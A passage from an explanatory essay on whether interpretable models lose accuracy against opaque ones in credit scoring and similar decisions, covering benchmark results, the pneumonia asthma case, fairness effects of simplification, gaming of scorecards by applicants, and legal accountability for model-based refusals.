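true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) log(N/δ) + √( (2σ²/n) log(N/δ) )

Here n is the number of training cases, N is the number of such models, and σ² is the largest variance among them. Nobody can calculate the bound in practice, because it depends on the whole population, but it shows that more variance allows a larger gap.

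A developer who tests models on held-out cases will notice that accuracy is lower there than on the training data, and will switch to a simpler class of model. Semenova and colleagues simulated this with four real datasets, adding noise by reversing outcomes at random. They then chose the depth of a decision tree by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The best depth fell as they added more noise.

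Simpler model classes contain a larger share of good models. Across 19 datasets, this share, called the Rashomon ratio, fell as trees and linear models became more complex. A developer who has moved to a simpler class therefore has many good models to choose from, some of which may be even simpler.

The last step is weaker than it sounds, because "good" here means close to the best model in the same class. For example, if a class contains only "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone", and half of all borrowers default, the two models perform equally well. The Rashomon ratio is then 100%, even though both models are useless. The argument therefore depends on the previous step, which requires the simpler class to do at least as well on held-out cases.

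The team's proof for trees is also limited because it assumes that every leaf of a good tree classifies at least θn more of the n training cases correctly than incorrectly. With θ at 0.01, such a tree can have at most 100 leaves, so the proof can't cover full seven-level trees, which have 128. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence connecting noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

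The bound also implies that noise matters less with more data. With 100 times as many cases and everything else equal, the bound's main term shrinks to a tenth of its size. A bank with tens of millions of records might therefore gain from a complex model even if its borrowers are as unpredictable as other lenders'.

### Why images and language are different

Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate work on images and language. The right answer in these tasks isn't noisy, since a photograph either contains a chair or doesn't, so a network can keep improving by learning finer distinctions. When a complicated function determines the outcomes exactly, there may be very few accurate models, and possibly no simple one. Some noise-free problems are still easy. Almost any method can read the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, because the classes are far apart.

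Simplicity is also harder to define for images, since a model that used only ten pixels would be no easier to understand. In her 2018 paper, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. A person can see which comparisons such a network made, but not how it learned to judge similarity.

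Rudin and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why surrogate trees often copy opaque models badly. A network always gives the same output for the same file, so a tree trained to imitate it has to fit a complicated target with no noise. If the lender instead trains a tree of the same size on whether its borrowers repaid, the tree may predict defaults as well as the network does. The lender therefore can't conclude from a surrogate's low fidelity that a small tree would be a poor credit model.

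### What direct comparisons found

In 2018, Fair Isaac, by then called FICO, helped to run a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. The data had 23 features, all from people's credit histories. Rudin and colleagues report how various models did on it:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
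| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Additive model in two layers | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Additive model with 11 features | 72.4% | 0.791 |
| Tree with seven leaves | about 72% | – |

The scores varied by about 0.02 between test samples, more than most of the differences in the table. The readable models therefore had no detectable loss of accuracy on this dataset.

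Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that readable models would do well on a much broader range of problems, since the borrowers in the data seem especially hard to predict. But if noise makes simple models competitive, as their own theory suggests, these models should do best on hard-to-predict groups, and success there is little evidence of how they would do on easier problems.

Older results covered more datasets. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The lost power may still matter. If always guessing the more common outcome is wrong 30% of the time and the best model is wrong 20% of the time, a simple model that achieves 90% of that improvement is wrong 21% of the time.

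Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, studied mainly newer additive models, including the EBM. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, their results are strong evidence against a trade-off but come from a narrow set of datasets. Their scoring method also ranked decision trees low on interpretability, which is odd.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is much larger, with 216 real datasets. It compares nine methods for predicting amounts and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Four methods appear in both groups, so the total of sixteen covers twelve distinct methods. On the 137 datasets with amounts, EBMs did best and plain linear models were among the worst. On the 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods showed no consistent differences. A lender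 that predicts whether people will default can therefore choose fairly freely among readable methods, while one that predicts how much money it will lose has more reason to avoid a plain linear model.

The study included no opaque model, so it can't show how much accuracy any of these methods loses. Its conclusion that modern interpretable methods can be competitive needs evidence from other studies.

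This study does bear on Rudin's explanation that Breiman gave trees a low grade partly because of CART. She and her colleagues cite tests in which CART rarely found a tree in the Rashomon set, but in this study ordinary greedy trees predicted slightly better than optimised ones. The optimised trees had far fewer nodes and took about 100 times as long to train.

### What a gap of 0.0014 means

Krishnamoorthy's July 2026 comparison did include the opaque models XGBoost and LightGBM, which are both large collections of boosted trees. Krishnamoorthy chose each method's settings using an inner round of cross-validation that never used the test cases. The averages below are for the 24 real datasets.

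| Model | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 87.85% |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 87.41% |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 87.39% |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 86.60% |
| Krishnamoorthy's method, version without pair formulas | 0.9002 | 86.81% |
| Krishnamoorthy's method, version with pair formulas | 0.8980 | 86.65% |

AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen person who defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. In 10,000 such pairs, LightGBM would rank 9,094 correctly and the EBM 9,080. Across all 40 datasets, including the 16 artificial ones, the difference between the two models was well within what chance could produce.

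The gap in accuracy is wider, at 44 extra mistakes per 10,000 decisions. The two measures can differ because AUC covers every possible cutoff, while accuracy depends on the cutoff the lender uses.

The more compact models, whose parts are few enough to check individually, lost more accuracy. RuleFit and the version of Krishnamoorthy's method without pair formulas ordered about 90 fewer pairs correctly than LightGBM, and the version with pair formulas ordered 114 fewer. Their accuracy was a little over one percentage point lower. The EBM avoided most of this loss, and a lender could read it curve by curve, but it had many times more parts to inspect.

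The average gap between LightGBM and the EBM is also small partly because large differences cancel out. LightGBM led by an average of 0.010 on the 14 real datasets with at least 5,000 cases, but trailed by 0.014 on the seven with fewer than 1,000. Leaving out one dataset of 155 hepatitis patients, on which the EBM scored 0.843 and LightGBM 0.781, triples the overall average gap to about 0.004. This pattern fits the argument about noise, since a complex model needs more cases before its extra flexibility improves its predictions.

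Results for individual datasets are more useful to a lender than the average.

| Dataset | Cases | LightGBM | EBM | RuleFit | Krishnamoorthy's method, without pair formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults | 30,000 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.779 | 0.772 |
| FICO credit data | 9,871 | 0.923 | 0.922 | 0.916 | 0.899 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.775 | 0.789 | 0.770 | 0.781 |
| Australian credit | 690 | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.930 |
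| Wine quality | 6,497 | 0.910 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.833 |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | 5,404 | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.915 |

LightGBM never beat the EBM by more than 0.001 on the credit data, but it did so by more than 0.05 on wine quality. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that EBMs will do well on every problem because they do well on average.

The FICO row is puzzling because Rudin and colleagues found AUCs of about 0.80 on what appears to be the same 23-feature dataset, while Krishnamoorthy's six methods scored between 0.87 and 0.92. The two studies probably prepared the data differently. The discrepancy affects the conclusion, because the most compact model lost nothing in one comparison and between two and five points in the other.

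Krishnamoorthy's settings may also have limited the accuracy of both models. XGBoost could use only 100 or 200 trees with three or four levels each, and tuning usually selected the larger option, which suggests that bigger models might have done better. The EBM could use only five pairs of features.

None of these benchmarks measures the accuracy a team can gain by reading its model and correcting the data. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using records from as far back as the 1880s or 1890s. Methods differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. But discussing readable models with the power company's engineers exposed errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly. This is one project with no comparison group, and a team with an opaque model and SHAP charts might have found some of the same errors.

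### Models that arrive already trained

A new kind of opaque model, the tabular foundation model, has made it harder for simpler models to compete. It is a neural network that its developer trains once on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A lender can give it a table of past borrowers and their outcomes, along with a new application, and it immediately predicts the new applicant's outcome without any change to its weights. The best-known family is TabPFN, from Prior Labs.

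*TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that its model led TabArena, a standard benchmark for tabular data, and did substantially better than tuned collections of trees. It also matched a complex ensemble that takes four hours to tune. *TabPFN-3* (May 2026) says foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized benchmarks.

The gains extend to predicting loan defaults. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets. The newest foundation models, particularly TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results without tuning. Their advantage was largest when there were few cases or when defaults were rare.

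That seems to conflict with the theory about noise, under which complex models should gain little on a small, noisy dataset. But the theory concerns what a developer can learn from that dataset, and a foundation model also uses patterns it learned from other tables. Rudin's claim that complex networks can't make progress on noisy problems now looks too strong. A simple model that predicts just as well might still exist, but a lender with 500 past borrowers may not have enough data to find it.

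EBMs roughly matched boosted trees in Krishnamoorthy's comparison, which did not include a foundation model. If foundation models beat boosted trees, EBMs probably trail the best opaque models by more than they did a few years ago. But a lender can't tell from a model's average rank how many defaults it would prevent. Noise also limits every method, because no amount of training on other tables can separate two identical files that lead to different outcomes.

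Foundation models may also perform better on benchmarks than in a bank. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that even the best earlier foundation models fell behind tuned conventional ones when the test cases came from a later period than the training cases, and on tables with very many rows or features. TabPFN-3.5 is competitive with heavily tuned models in these situations. A lender always uses data on past borrowers to make predictions about future ones, so a test on later borrowers matters more to it than a random split.

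A foundation model also makes explanations harder, because its prediction for one applicant depends on both the network's weights and the whole table of past borrowers that the lender supplies with her application. Changing that table could change her result even if her file and the weights stayed the same.

### How many features are enough?

In early work on credit scoring, Hoadley found that all his models with between 27 and 36 features performed equally well on test data. That suggests the last nine features added nothing, but he didn't claim that a model with ten features would do as well. On the FICO competition data, the additive model with 11 features did about as well as the opaque models that had all 23 available.

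The most famous comparison concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 items of information. Rudin compared it with a rule list that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups and no arrest for everyone else:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

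COMPAS and the simpler model had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms on data from Broward County, Florida. This is good evidence that most of COMPAS's 130 items added little. It is weaker evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy, because COMPAS may be secret rather than opaque. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin herself notes that it would probably be readable if its owner disclosed it.

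Krishnamoorthy's comparison uses 7,214 records from the COMPAS data, with seven features each, and all six methods scored between 0.728 and 0.731. Two large collections of boosted trees had no meaningful advantage over the compact models. Given pairs of one person who was rearrested and one who wasn't, even the best model puts about 27 of every 100 in the wrong order. Much of what determines a new arrest is therefore either chance or missing from the records.

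A model with fewer features also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical errors. In Rudin's example, staff enter 130 items, each with a 1% chance of a mistake. The chance of at least one mistake in a file is then 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With three items, it is 3%. A benchmark on clean data doesn't include these errors, so it may understate how well a model with few features does in daily use.

Having the right parts in a model matters more than having many. When Krishnamoorthy raised the size limit on one version of the method, so that it used about 218 parts instead of 125, its average AUC stayed at about 0.907. A compact model can also beat a far larger one when its form suits the problem. On an artificial dataset with 100 features, where two hidden pairs determined the outcome, the version with pair formulas scored 0.960 and LightGBM scored 0.870. This is a favourable case, because Krishnamoorthy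 designed the method to find such pairs.

### When simplifying costs little

A simpler model is likely to lose little accuracy when outcomes are noisy, the features already mean something to people, and most effects come from single features or pairs. Having thousands of training cases rather than millions also helps, although foundation models have made simple methods less competitive on small datasets than they used to be. Ordinary credit and recidivism data often meet these conditions, but photographs and free text don't.

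A developer can measure the loss in accuracy directly instead of relying on the theory. Rudin and colleagues recommend finding out how well opaque models perform and then trying to match them with modern interpretable methods. The opaque models should now include a tabular foundation model as well as boosted trees. Both kinds of model need a similar amount of tuning, or any gap in accuracy will mostly reflect the difference in tuning. If very different methods perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it's worth searching for a simpler model.

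The test should use borrowers from a later period and the cutoff that the lender will apply. Suppose a network and a small tree both classify 10,000 such borrowers and disagree on 400 of them. The network classifies 215 of the 400 correctly and the tree classifies the other 185 correctly, so the tree makes 30 more mistakes. Chance typically produces a difference of around √400 = 20, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 69 mistakes per 10,000. The lender needs to decide before the test how large a loss it would accept. The tree passes if that limit is 100 mistakes, but the lender needs more data if it is 50.

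A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it usually can't check either model's accuracy on the applicants it refused.

The developer can then find out how simple the model can be. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a linear model or a tree, moving on to an additive model, and measuring the gain at each step. Schneider and Thomas, in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, automate a similar search. Their program looks for models that predict well while using few features, few interactions and few effects that change direction. It returns a range of models, so the developer can see how much accuracy the model would lose with each simplification.

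Rudin proposed in 2018 that any organisation introducing an opaque model should have to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. A lender that has run these tests would already have the figures. The requirement would work only if someone checked how hard the lender had tried to make the alternatives accurate, because the lender could make an opaque model look necessary by comparing it with a badly tuned decision tree.

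## Does a simpler model serve people better?

A model can do well on every accuracy test and still be dangerous to use. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers still chose logistic regression for real patients.

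### The asthma rule

Another of the project's models consisted of if-then rules that anyone could read. It was less accurate than the networks, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the doctors about this rule at their next meeting, and the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

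The rule was therefore correct about patients who received intensive care, but the hospital wanted the model to help decide who should receive it. If the hospital had followed the rule, it would have sent home the people whom intensive care was keeping alive. Testing the model on more records wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics in those records had received the same treatment and the rule would have made the predictions more accurate. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says such a model is suitable for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

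The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, although they couldn't look inside to check. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining a network without the asthmatic patients, but they couldn't find out whether the network had learned other patterns like it. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct that model by changing a single weight.

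Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained an additive model with ten pair terms. It predicted deaths slightly better than a random forest, and it also associated asthma with lower risk. An expert could delete or redraw the asthma term without changing the rest of the model. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients, like those with asthma, got earlier and more aggressive care.

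The 1990s project had missed these two patterns, even though its team had insisted on a model that people could read. A readable model only helps if someone who knows the field questions what looks wrong in it, and even then a false pattern that looks plausible will probably survive. Today a team could also run SHAP on a network and would probably see that asthma lowers the predicted risk. So a team no longer needs a readable model to find an error like this one, but a readable model is still much easier to correct.

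### Do people make better decisions with a readable model?

The pneumonia team could discuss a single rule at a meeting, but loan officers and caseworkers have to judge one file after another. Experiments suggest that showing them how a model works can make them worse at noticing its mistakes.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online and hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and, for nearly all of them, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

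In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula. On ordinary apartments, people in every group would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

The researchers also included apartments that the model priced badly. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was priced $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't.

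| Experiment | People recruited | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

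Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the apartment. Another possible explanation is anchoring, because the first two experiments had people guess the model's prediction before giving their own. Those who could see the formula may have accurately guessed the model's prediction, which was far too high, and then stuck to it. The fourth experiment dropped this step and the effect remained, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation.

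The participants were members of the public who were paid a small fee to price apartments, and an experienced loan officer might behave differently. The researchers found apartments that would fool the model by reading its formula and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. Reading the formula helped them predict the model's errors, but having it on screen made it harder for participants to notice those errors in a particular case. A lender could use both findings by having specialists study the scorecard before adopting it, and then asking loan officers to make their own assessment before they see the score. It could also flag unusual files automatically.

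In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested people closer to the work, 168 employed in education and 168 in real estate. The education group used models that predicted whether a student would fail, and the real estate group used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one opaque model, a random forest with or without SHAP charts. Participants had to predict the model's output for one case and name the model's most important feature overall.

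People did about equally well with readable and opaque models on both tasks. In the education study, they were best at predicting the output of the random forest without SHAP, the version that came with the least information. They were worst at identifying the most important feature when using decision trees, because they often picked the question at the top of the tree or one at the end of a branch. They also rated the readable models as more confusing.

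These results don't show that a random forest is as easy to understand as a small tree. Everyone received a summary of which features mattered most, including the people with an opaque model, so the study compared a summary alone with a summary plus a diagram, formula or chart. Each person answered only one question of each kind per model, and random guesses about a yes-or-no output would be right half the time. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that some people misunderstood the question about the most important feature and answered for the individual case instead.

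Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that an applicant will understand a tree diagram in a refusal letter. The lawyers in State and colleagues' 2025 study had similar trouble with SHAP charts, and several asked for plain text. Someone still has to write that text, although a readable model makes it easier to write accurately.

### Who loses when a model ignores a feature?

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) argues that simplifying a rule can harm disadvantaged groups, even though people often expect simple rules to be fairer, partly because anyone can inspect them. In the paper's example, a college stops reading application essays. Students from poorly funded schools may write strong essays less often, but those who write them lose a way to stand out.

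Suppose a lender has 200 applicants with the same income, 100 from an advantaged group A and 100 from a disadvantaged group D. Apart from their group, they differ only in whether they have a good record of paying rent.

| | Good rent record | No good rent record |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in group A | 80 | 20 |
| Applicants in group D | 40 | 60 |
| Share who would repay, in either group | 90% | 50% |

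Among applicants with the same rent record, group membership makes no difference to repayment. To simplify its model, the lender drops the rent record. All 200 applicants now look the same, so each gets a score of 74%, their average chance of repaying. The lender has enough money for 40 loans and could choose among the applicants in several ways.

| Rule | Expected loans repaid | Expected loans to group D |
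|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rent record and draw lots | 29.6 | 20 |
| Ignore the rent record and put group A first | 32.8 | 0 |
| Draw lots among everyone with a good rent record | 36 | about 13 |
| Lend to people in group D with a good rent record | 36 | 40 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove two general results that this example illustrates. They compare rules on efficiency, which is the average quality of the people approved, and equity, which is the share of those people who come from group D. The first result is that for every simple rule, some more complex rule does at least as well on both measures however many applicants the lender approves, and strictly better on both for some number of approvals. Here, lending to people in group D with good rent records is both more efficient and more equitable than drawing lots among everyone.

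Their other result is that simplifying the model gives the lender a reason to discriminate. A lender that knows the rent record gains nothing by also knowing an applicant's group. Without the rent record, it can make more money by putting group A first, because 82% of group A would repay and only 66% of group D would.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Agan and Starr found in a large field experiment that racial gaps in callbacks grew after these policies took effect. Employers who could no longer see applicants' records may have relied more on race.

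If a model can use only one feature, group membership can predict better than any single qualification. Suppose a job requires at least two of three skills. Each skill is held by 90% of group A and 10% of group D, independently of the others, and the groups are the same size. If an employer hires everyone with one particular skill, it hires half the applicants, and 91.0% of them are qualified. If it hires everyone in group A instead, 97.2% are qualified. The numbers are extreme, but the example shows how a very short model can use a feature that has no effect on the work.

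### How far the argument reaches

The better rule in the first theorem can depend on treating the groups differently. In the rent example, no rule that ignores group membership beats drawing lots among everyone on both measures. Such a rule can get more loans repaid only by favouring people with good rent records, and only a third of those people belong to group D. Putting the rent record back while ignoring group membership would reduce group D's loans from 20 to about 13. If the groups were races or sexes, an American lender generally couldn't use the best rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that institutions may legally consider many kinds of disadvantage, such as coming from a poor region.

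But the 40 people in group D with good rent records would benefit even from the rule that ignores groups. Their chance of getting a loan rises from one in five when the lender draws lots among everyone to one in three when it considers rent records. People without good records lose out. Whether dropping the feature hurts "the disadvantaged group" therefore depends on whether we consider the group's total number of loans or only its members with good rent records.

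The theorems also assume a strict form of disadvantage. If f is the true quality of applicants with a given set of features, then whenever f(x) > f(x′),

(number in A with x) / (number in D with x) > (number in A with x′) / (number in D with x′)

In the rent example, the ratios are 80/40 = 2 and 20/60 = 0.33, so the condition holds. With many features, the condition has to hold for every pair of possible files, and real data will often violate it. A lower average for group D is not enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case where group A is better on average, but group D is better both among people who have a certain feature and among people who lack it. In that case, telling a simple model each person's group helps group D and makes the model more accurate.

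Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove their results for models that sort people into groups and give everyone in a group the group's average score, as a small decision tree does. They leave open whether anything similar holds for linear formulas, so the results don't directly apply to most scorecards. They also show only that a better rule exists, given the true quality of every applicant. A lender with 1,000 past borrowers might not be able to find that rule, and a complex model that fits chance patterns in the data could be worse for everyone.

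Despite these limits, the argument is a good reason for lenders to check which applicants would benefit from a feature before dropping it for adding little accuracy on average. Rent records, for example, may matter very little for applicants with long credit histories but a great deal for those with none.

### Why deleting a protected attribute isn't enough

A lender that is barred from considering an applicant's group can delete that information, but much of it can still be inferred from other features. Suppose 90 of the 100 people in group D live in the north of the city and 90 of the 100 in group A live in the south. Within each group, northerners and southerners are equally likely to have a good rent record. If the lender drops the rent record but keeps the postcode, it will find that 80.4% of southerners would repay but only 67.6% of northerners. With 40 loans to make, it will lend only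 in the south, and group D will get about four loans instead of 20, because the postcode acts as a proxy, or stand-in, for group membership.

If the lender puts the rent record back, the postcode stops being useful, because 90% of people with a good record repay wherever they live. So removing an input from a model can make a proxy more influential. Real lenders often can't solve the problem this way, because the information the postcode stands in for may never have been recorded.

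Postcodes were always the most important features in Bell and colleagues' early housing models. The researchers removed them, partly because postcodes in the United States correlate strongly with race and using them raised concerns about redlining, the practice of denying services to whole neighbourhoods. Other features of a house may also correlate with the race of the people who live nearby, so removing postcodes doesn't guarantee that the model has no proxies for race left.

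The pneumonia researchers would have faced the same difficulty if they had deleted asthma from the data and retrained a network, because the network could have used other features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, to identify many of the asthmatics. With an additive model, an expert can leave asthma in during training and remove its term afterwards, so the other curves don't absorb its effect.

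A short model has fewer features that could act as proxies for traits such as age or ethnicity, and a reader will notice a postcode at once in a five-line scorecard. But nobody can tell by looking at "time at current address" how strongly it correlates with those traits among a lender's applicants. To find out, the lender needs data on those traits, which it may have deleted in order to be fair.

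### Does a readable rule invite gaming?

People can only game a rule if they know something about it, so the risk of gaming comes mainly from disclosure. Applicants can learn to game even an opaque model by trial and error or from the counterfactual explanations in a lender's letters. But a short rule is usually easier to game once it is public, because each feature carries more weight and applicants have fewer things to change.

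Chi and Birbil's five-line scorecard shows that the same change in a score can reflect either a real improvement or a trick. The borrower with 16 points got six of them for using 60% of her credit limit. Suppose she owes €6,000 on a €10,000 limit. If she pays off €3,000, she will be using 30% of her limit and her total will fall to 13 points, which lowers her predicted risk from 26.8% to 14.0%. She could get the same result by persuading her bank to raise the limit to €20,000, although she would still owe €6,000.

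Paying off debt probably makes her more likely to repay a new loan, because her monthly payments fall. A higher limit by itself doesn't, and may tempt her to borrow more. The test is whether changing the feature in that particular way would improve the outcome. We can't tell this from a model's accuracy, because the model learns which borrowers tend to default, not what happens when a borrower changes something.

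Caruana and colleagues make the same distinction about a second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a very high predicted risk, the six most important terms were all medicines, including chemotherapy drugs and a drug for nausea. They describe the model as "not causal". These drugs were signs that the patient had a serious cancer that might not be responding to treatment. Withholding the nausea drug would lower the patient's score without making a return any less likely.

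Gaming also hurts people who make real improvements. Suppose 200 borrowers reduce their scores from 16 to 13 points, half by paying off debt and half by raising their credit limits. If the first half now default at a rate of 14.0% and the others still default at 26.8%, the average is 20.4%. When the lender updates its scorecard, it will rate all such borrowers as riskier than it did before, including those who paid off debt and are less risky than the average.

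A lender can reduce the problem by choosing features that are hard to change without becoming a better risk. In this example, it could measure debt against income instead of against the credit limit, so that a higher limit would no longer help. Publishing the rule would then be less risky, because applicants who followed it would mostly be doing what the lender wants. Hiring rules like the one about web browsers are easier to game. Once applicants know which browser the employer prefers, they can install it in a few minutes, and their choice of browser no longer predicts how long they will stay.

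## Can a decision-maker be held to account without explaining the model?

A court can fine a bank for discriminating against women without knowing how the bank's model works. Managers chose the model, set the cutoff and decided how much to check it, and outsiders can question those choices even if nobody can follow the model's calculations. On this view, accountability applies to people and procedures, so an opaque model may be acceptable if there is good enough evidence about how people built it, how they use it and how well it performs.

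### Why describing a rule doesn't justify it

Selbst and Barocas support part of this view. People who ask for readable models usually expect to judge the rules by intuition, as the doctors did when they saw that asthma seemed to lower the risk of dying from pneumonia. Intuition works when a rule is obviously right or wrong, but if the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead, even a specialist might not have known whether the link was an accident in the data or a discovery.

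People also accept intuitive explanations too easily. Selbst and Barocas discuss a model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photo backgrounds. The mistake seems easy to explain, since wolves tend to live in snowy places. But while writing their article, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they looked it up. They concluded that the opposite mistake would have seemed just as easy to explain.

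They therefore want to know why the developers ended up with these rules. A lender that wants to avoid defaults would train its model to predict default, while one that wants to maximise profit would train it to predict profit per applicant. A lender that wants to reach people whom others overlook might look for unusual sources of data. How the lender uses the model matters too. The lender could automatically refuse everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, or have a loan officer decide every case between 40% and 60%. A predatory lender could use an accurate model to find people with few other options and charge them more than their risk warrants. Anyone can condemn that practice without knowing how the model predicts default.

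Selbst and Barocas's main example is an imaginary lawsuit. A lender's model uses social media data, which predicts default reliably for no apparent reason, and the model rejects Black applicants disproportionately often. The applicants sue, and Selbst and Barocas assume that American credit law allows such a claim. A lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness, and she can only answer that the data showed a connection. A court that required the model's rules to be intuitive would rule against the lender at this point.

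With good records, the engineer might be able to show that her team had tested the model without the social media data and found a larger racial gap, or that more intuitive features worked equally well but were very expensive to collect. The court might not accept cost as an excuse, but it would be judging a choice that somebody made, and it would know what the alternatives were.

A law could require developers to publish such records as an impact statement, modelled on the ones American agencies write about environmental effects. The statement would cover the options the developers rejected, and the public could comment on a draft. Alternatively, the records could stay private until a regulator or court asks for them, which is roughly how the GDPR's data protection impact assessments work.

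The weakness of this approach is that the lender writes the records. A team that expects a lawsuit can easily write that it considered the alternatives carefully. Records are more convincing if they include results that an outsider can reproduce, such as refusal rates with and without the social media data. Selbst and Barocas still consider a description of the model necessary, and want the records to supply what it leaves out.

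### Justifiable instead of explainable

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (August 2026), Górski argues that lenders owe consumers a justification. The argument relies on a distinction between how people reach a conclusion (the "context of discovery" in philosophy) and the reasons that support it (the "context of justification"). A judge has to state the facts and the law and argue from them to the verdict, but is not expected to publish a record of which neurons fired during the trial. In Górski's view, technical explanation methods often give borrowers something closer to the record of neurons than to the judge's argument.

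A Polish court may consult an expert, but it can't justify its judgment merely by writing that the expert has decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score bought from another company should meet the same standard.

A justification would connect the facts of the case to the relevant law and contract terms in an argument that the borrower can dispute. For example, the bank might write that repayments would take up 45% of her income, that it has to assess whether she can afford the loan, and that its policy caps repayments at 40%. She could reply that the bank had counted one of her debts twice. Such a letter would be far more useful to her than being told that debt had a SHAP value of −0.15.

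Despite the title, Górski wants lenders to provide this justification in addition to a technical explanation. A justification alone could have nothing to do with why the network refused the loan. The argument about affordability might be sound even if the network refused the borrower mainly because of her postcode.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, object to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's argument that a bank can justify refusing an applicant with any legitimate reason that fits the applicant's data, whether or not it led to the refusal. They describe an imaginary judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences out of racism and cites their lack of remorse each time. Lack of remorse may be a legitimate reason, and each defendant may have shown none. But the judge never uses this reason against white defendants, and nobody could discover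 that from a single judgment.

An auditor could test a bank's justifications for the same fault. If the bank says that 45% of income is too much, the auditor can look up everyone else who exceeded 40%. Suppose there were 300 and the bank lent to 240. The stated reason then can't explain why it refused this borrower. If the bank refused all 300, its decisions fit the reason, but it is following a rule that anyone can read and hardly needs a network for these cases.

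Górski suggests that language models, supported by a layer of expert rules, could write the justifications. That would make the auditor's test more important, because a language model can produce a plausible argument for almost any refusal.

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank's neural network estimates that she has an 18% chance of defaulting, and the bank refuses anyone above 15%. It can't explain how the network arrived at 18%, so it offers other evidence that it treated her properly.

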